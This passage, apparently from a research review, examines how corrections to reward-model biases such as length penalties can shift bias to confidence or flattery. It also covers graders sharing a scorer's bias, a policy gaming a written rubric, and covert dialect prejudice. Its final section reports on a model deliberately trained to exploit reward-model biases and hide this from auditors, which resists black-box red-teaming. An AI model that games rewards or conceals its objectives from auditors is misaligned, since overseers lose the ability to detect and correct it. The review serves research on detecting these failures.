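A companion theorem shows that developers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring how the answers of the two policies differ in true quality and in each irrelevant feature that the correction did not target. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. After correcting a score for length, developers can therefore train or select with both versions of the score and compare the answers for confidence, flattery and any other feature that might have changed.

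Measuring true quality is the hard part. Maths problems have answer keys, but to assess open-ended conversation, developers need people or a judge whose errors differ from the scorer's.

Comparing averages can also miss a change. If half the answers become much more confident and the other half become less confident by the same amount, the average stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their classification would miss this.

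Corrections often change the spread of the scores too. If a correction halves every score, training shifts every feature of the outputs less, as it would with a larger $\beta$. A developer could easily mistake this for the removal of a bias. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction would reveal the change in spread, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

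Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the counterfactual tests. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
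| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (written answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Checking only length and MMLU would miss the harm done by the strongest penalty. Answers became 17 percent shorter and multiple-choice accuracy held steady, but accuracy on factual questions without answer options fell by 15 percentage points, while the policy's stated confidence rose by 4. Its confidence also became less informative. The probability that it stated more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

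In the control runs, which used reinforcement learning without the penalty, accuracy and confidence ended where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

A length penalty could make a policy more confident because hedges lengthen an answer and, as Fein and colleagues found, reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. This explanation is plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence when it scored the new policy's answers. They also measured confidence as a probability that the policy stated when asked, which isn't quite the same as leaving out "I think".

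The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Of those 19 points, 15 came from the policy being wrong more often and only 4 from higher stated confidence. The result fits the definition of substitution, since an untargeted feature moved and quality fell. But it doesn't show that pressure to sound confident made the answers wrong, because a strong penalty may have damaged the policy's factual answers more directly.

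The size of the loss is also uncertain. With four runs per setting, the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 under the strongest penalty, which is still below the interval without a penalty (0.53 to 0.58). The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

Other policies may respond to a length penalty differently. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining problem seemed to be overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if one policy becomes overconfident and another too cautious, developers can't predict from the penalty alone which feature to watch.

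A length penalty could also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users decided that they had. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post.

That link depends on how one measures flattery. When the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster had no reliable association with the length of the longer response. In the training run, the policy did not become significantly more likely to abandon correct answers.

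### Retests of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts the average score at each length, and the method of Fein and colleagues, which subtracts a length direction from the hidden state. For each of five reward models, they selected the highest-scoring of 64 answers, with and without the corrections.

Calibration easily passed its own test, cutting the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all the AlpacaEval answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and the results within prompts were different. The table gives the average correlation between score and length within a prompt, with the value before calibration first.

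| Reward model | AlpacaEval prompts | School maths | Win rate against uncorrected choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | –0.061 → –0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → –0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → –0.138 | –0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → –0.228 | –0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% |

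On general prompts, calibration made three reward models favour shorter answers instead of longer ones. On maths problems, it made all four of the newer models favour longer answers more than before. Only DeBERTa, the oldest model, moved closer to neutral on both.

For example, suppose a request for a recipe gets answers of 100 and 200 words that score 1.0 and 1.1, and a request for an essay gets answers of 500 and 600 words that score 3.0 and 3.1. Within each prompt, an extra 100 words adds 0.1 points. A straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.48 points per 100 words, mostly because the essays scored higher than the recipes. After that line is subtracted, the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.38 points below the shorter one, instead of 0.1 above it. If instead hard maths problems get long solutions and low scores, the line slopes downwards, and subtracting it rewards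 length.

The gap between the essays and the recipes may not even mean anything, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts.

The effects on the chosen answers were mostly small. The win rates in the table, which come from a judge that adjusts for length, range from 1.8 points below an even split to 1.2 above it. The model with the largest reversal, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, had the best win rate, so the within-prompt correlation doesn't predict the outcome well by itself. The clearest loss was in maths, where the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B chose fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

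Subtracting a direction did better, improving the choices of four of the five models on general prompts. This may be partly because Fein and colleagues built the direction by comparing answers to the same prompt, as best-of-N does.

The retest doesn't meet the standard that Lamparth and colleagues set for others. They did not measure the confidence or flattery of the chosen answers, so they can't tell whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution, or whether the four improvements were clean.

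### What 30 studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in 30 published works on correcting reward models and policies. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, although the evidence for two of the five comes from the retest. Twelve others reported better outputs but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on output quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy's answers were.

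Many of the 30 corrections may have worked, but a reader can't tell which ones did. The survey applies a standard that did not exist when most of the researchers ran their experiments. Its criticism extends to work by three of its co-authors, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, who helped develop one of the five methods with a recorded failure.

The usual evidence can be ambiguous. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training pairs to make it less biased on RM-Bench, and accuracy in one of the benchmark's easier safety categories fell by 44 points. They traced the loss to the reduced weight on pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The correction may have removed a reliance on length that had been useful there, or it may have given the reward model a new preference for refusing. They did not train a policy, so nobody knows which of these a policy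 would have learned.

*BiasReducer* came closer to the standard because it checked the trained policies' answers for sycophancy as well as wordiness and quality.

Even a thorough comparison covers only the features on its list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". It is sensible to include length, confidence and sycophancy on every list, but some biases are hard to anticipate. No list drawn up in 2025 would have included goblins, for example. Automated searches for reward-model biases can suggest more features. Developers then have to measure those features in the trained policy's answers, because the searches test the reward model on responses chosen by other people.

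Lamparth and colleagues also recommend testing each correction with at least two generators from different model families, since the generator alone can determine the outcome. This takes little compute with best-of-N but a lot with reinforcement learning, which probably explains why so few researchers do it.

### Grading outputs with the scorer that selected them

Comparing outputs fails if the grader has the same bias as the scorer. The extreme case is grading with the scorer itself. The verifier from the theory section accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. On questions that the generator gets right 1 percent of the time, only 8 percent of the accepted answers are correct. If the developers grade those answers with the same verifier and its verdicts don't change, it will approve all of them, including the wrong ones.

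Reward models have the same problem in a less obvious form. In the earlier example with similar candidates, the reward model's score was quality plus 0.5 times an irrelevant feature, and quality had a standard deviation of only 0.2. Best-of-16 raised the average score by 0.95 points, of which 0.13 came from better answers and 0.82 from the feature. A developer who reported the score gain would overstate the improvement sevenfold. With a different grader that had half the bias, the measured gain would be 0.54, still four times the true figure.

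More optimisation raises the reported score further. Because the policy is trained to raise that score, the increase shows that the optimisation is working but gives little evidence about the quality of the answers.

Using another model as the grader isn't enough if both models work from the same instructions. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained a policy with a weak language model that checked answers against a written list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the weak model had newly credited early in training, and 65 percent by the end. The policy had learned to satisfy half of a two-part criterion, or to hint at a point without making it.

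Judges who worked without the list were harsher, rating the trained policy above its starting point for completeness but below it for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. The list mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a stronger judge applying it could catch wrongly given credit but had no basis for penalizing an answer that was long and partly wrong. These results come from a single training run.

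### Prejudice that appears only in dialect

A policy can also pass a test because the test makes it too obvious which bias is being checked. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the traits language models associate with African Americans when the prompt mentions race (*overt* stereotypes) with the traits they associate with a speaker when only the dialect of the text suggests race (*covert* stereotypes).

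Overt stereotypes about African Americans were much more positive in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, than in GPT-3, which it had trained without it, but covert stereotypes showed no visible improvement. Anyone who tested GPT-3.5 only by asking it about African Americans would have concluded that human feedback had removed most of the prejudice.

Annotators may have caused the difference unintentionally. They reject openly racist answers, so a reward model learns to penalise such answers. But they can't tell whether a single harsh judgement of a speaker's character is prejudiced, because it may be fair. The prejudice shows only when someone compares the answers to the same content in two dialects, and ordinary preference data contain no such pairs.

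Training datasets also contain little text in dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets, and that the filters used to clean those datasets disproportionately remove it. Filtering can thus make a bias harder to correct later, because it discards the text that a correction would need.

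GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and they may differ in more than human feedback. Comparing them gives good evidence that training can remove the open form of a prejudice and leave the hidden form, but poor evidence about chatbots in use now. More recently, Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models and found lower accuracy on text converted into the dialect, which is a different problem from negative stereotypes about its speakers.

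Adding "I am black." to a response and rewriting it in African American Language produce different kinds of counterfactual pairs, and a scorer or policy that passes a test using one kind can fail a test using the other.

### A model trained to conceal what it rewards

Every test of outputs assumes that a policy behaves the same way in the test as in use. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model that breaks this assumption. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as having learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

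*AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark of auditing methods, reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed. The teams were also asked to find a planted behaviour, whereas a developer checking an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and may stop after a few clean results.

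How auditors examine the model also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a public copy of the model so that others could practise on it. They report in a crosspost of their announcement that it withstands *black-box red-teaming*, in which testers try to expose a behaviour using only the model's replies. Measuring confidence or flattery in such a model's test answers could wrongly suggest that the bias is gone, even if the list of features is complete.

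*AuditBench* extends the idea to a wider range of hidden behaviours and varies how strongly the models resist discovery. The paper points out that a model that confesses when asked is trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for one that conceals its behaviour. An auditing method that has succeeded only on models that confess may therefore fail on models that conceal what they do.

These researchers trained their models to hide something, and nobody has shown that ordinary training on a biased reward model produces deliberate concealment. But a policy can pass a test without concealing anything if the test leaves out the situations where it misbehaves. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which safety training removed misbehaviour on prompts like those used in the training, but not when the model worked as an agent on longer tasks. Tests using only the first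 kind of prompt would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.
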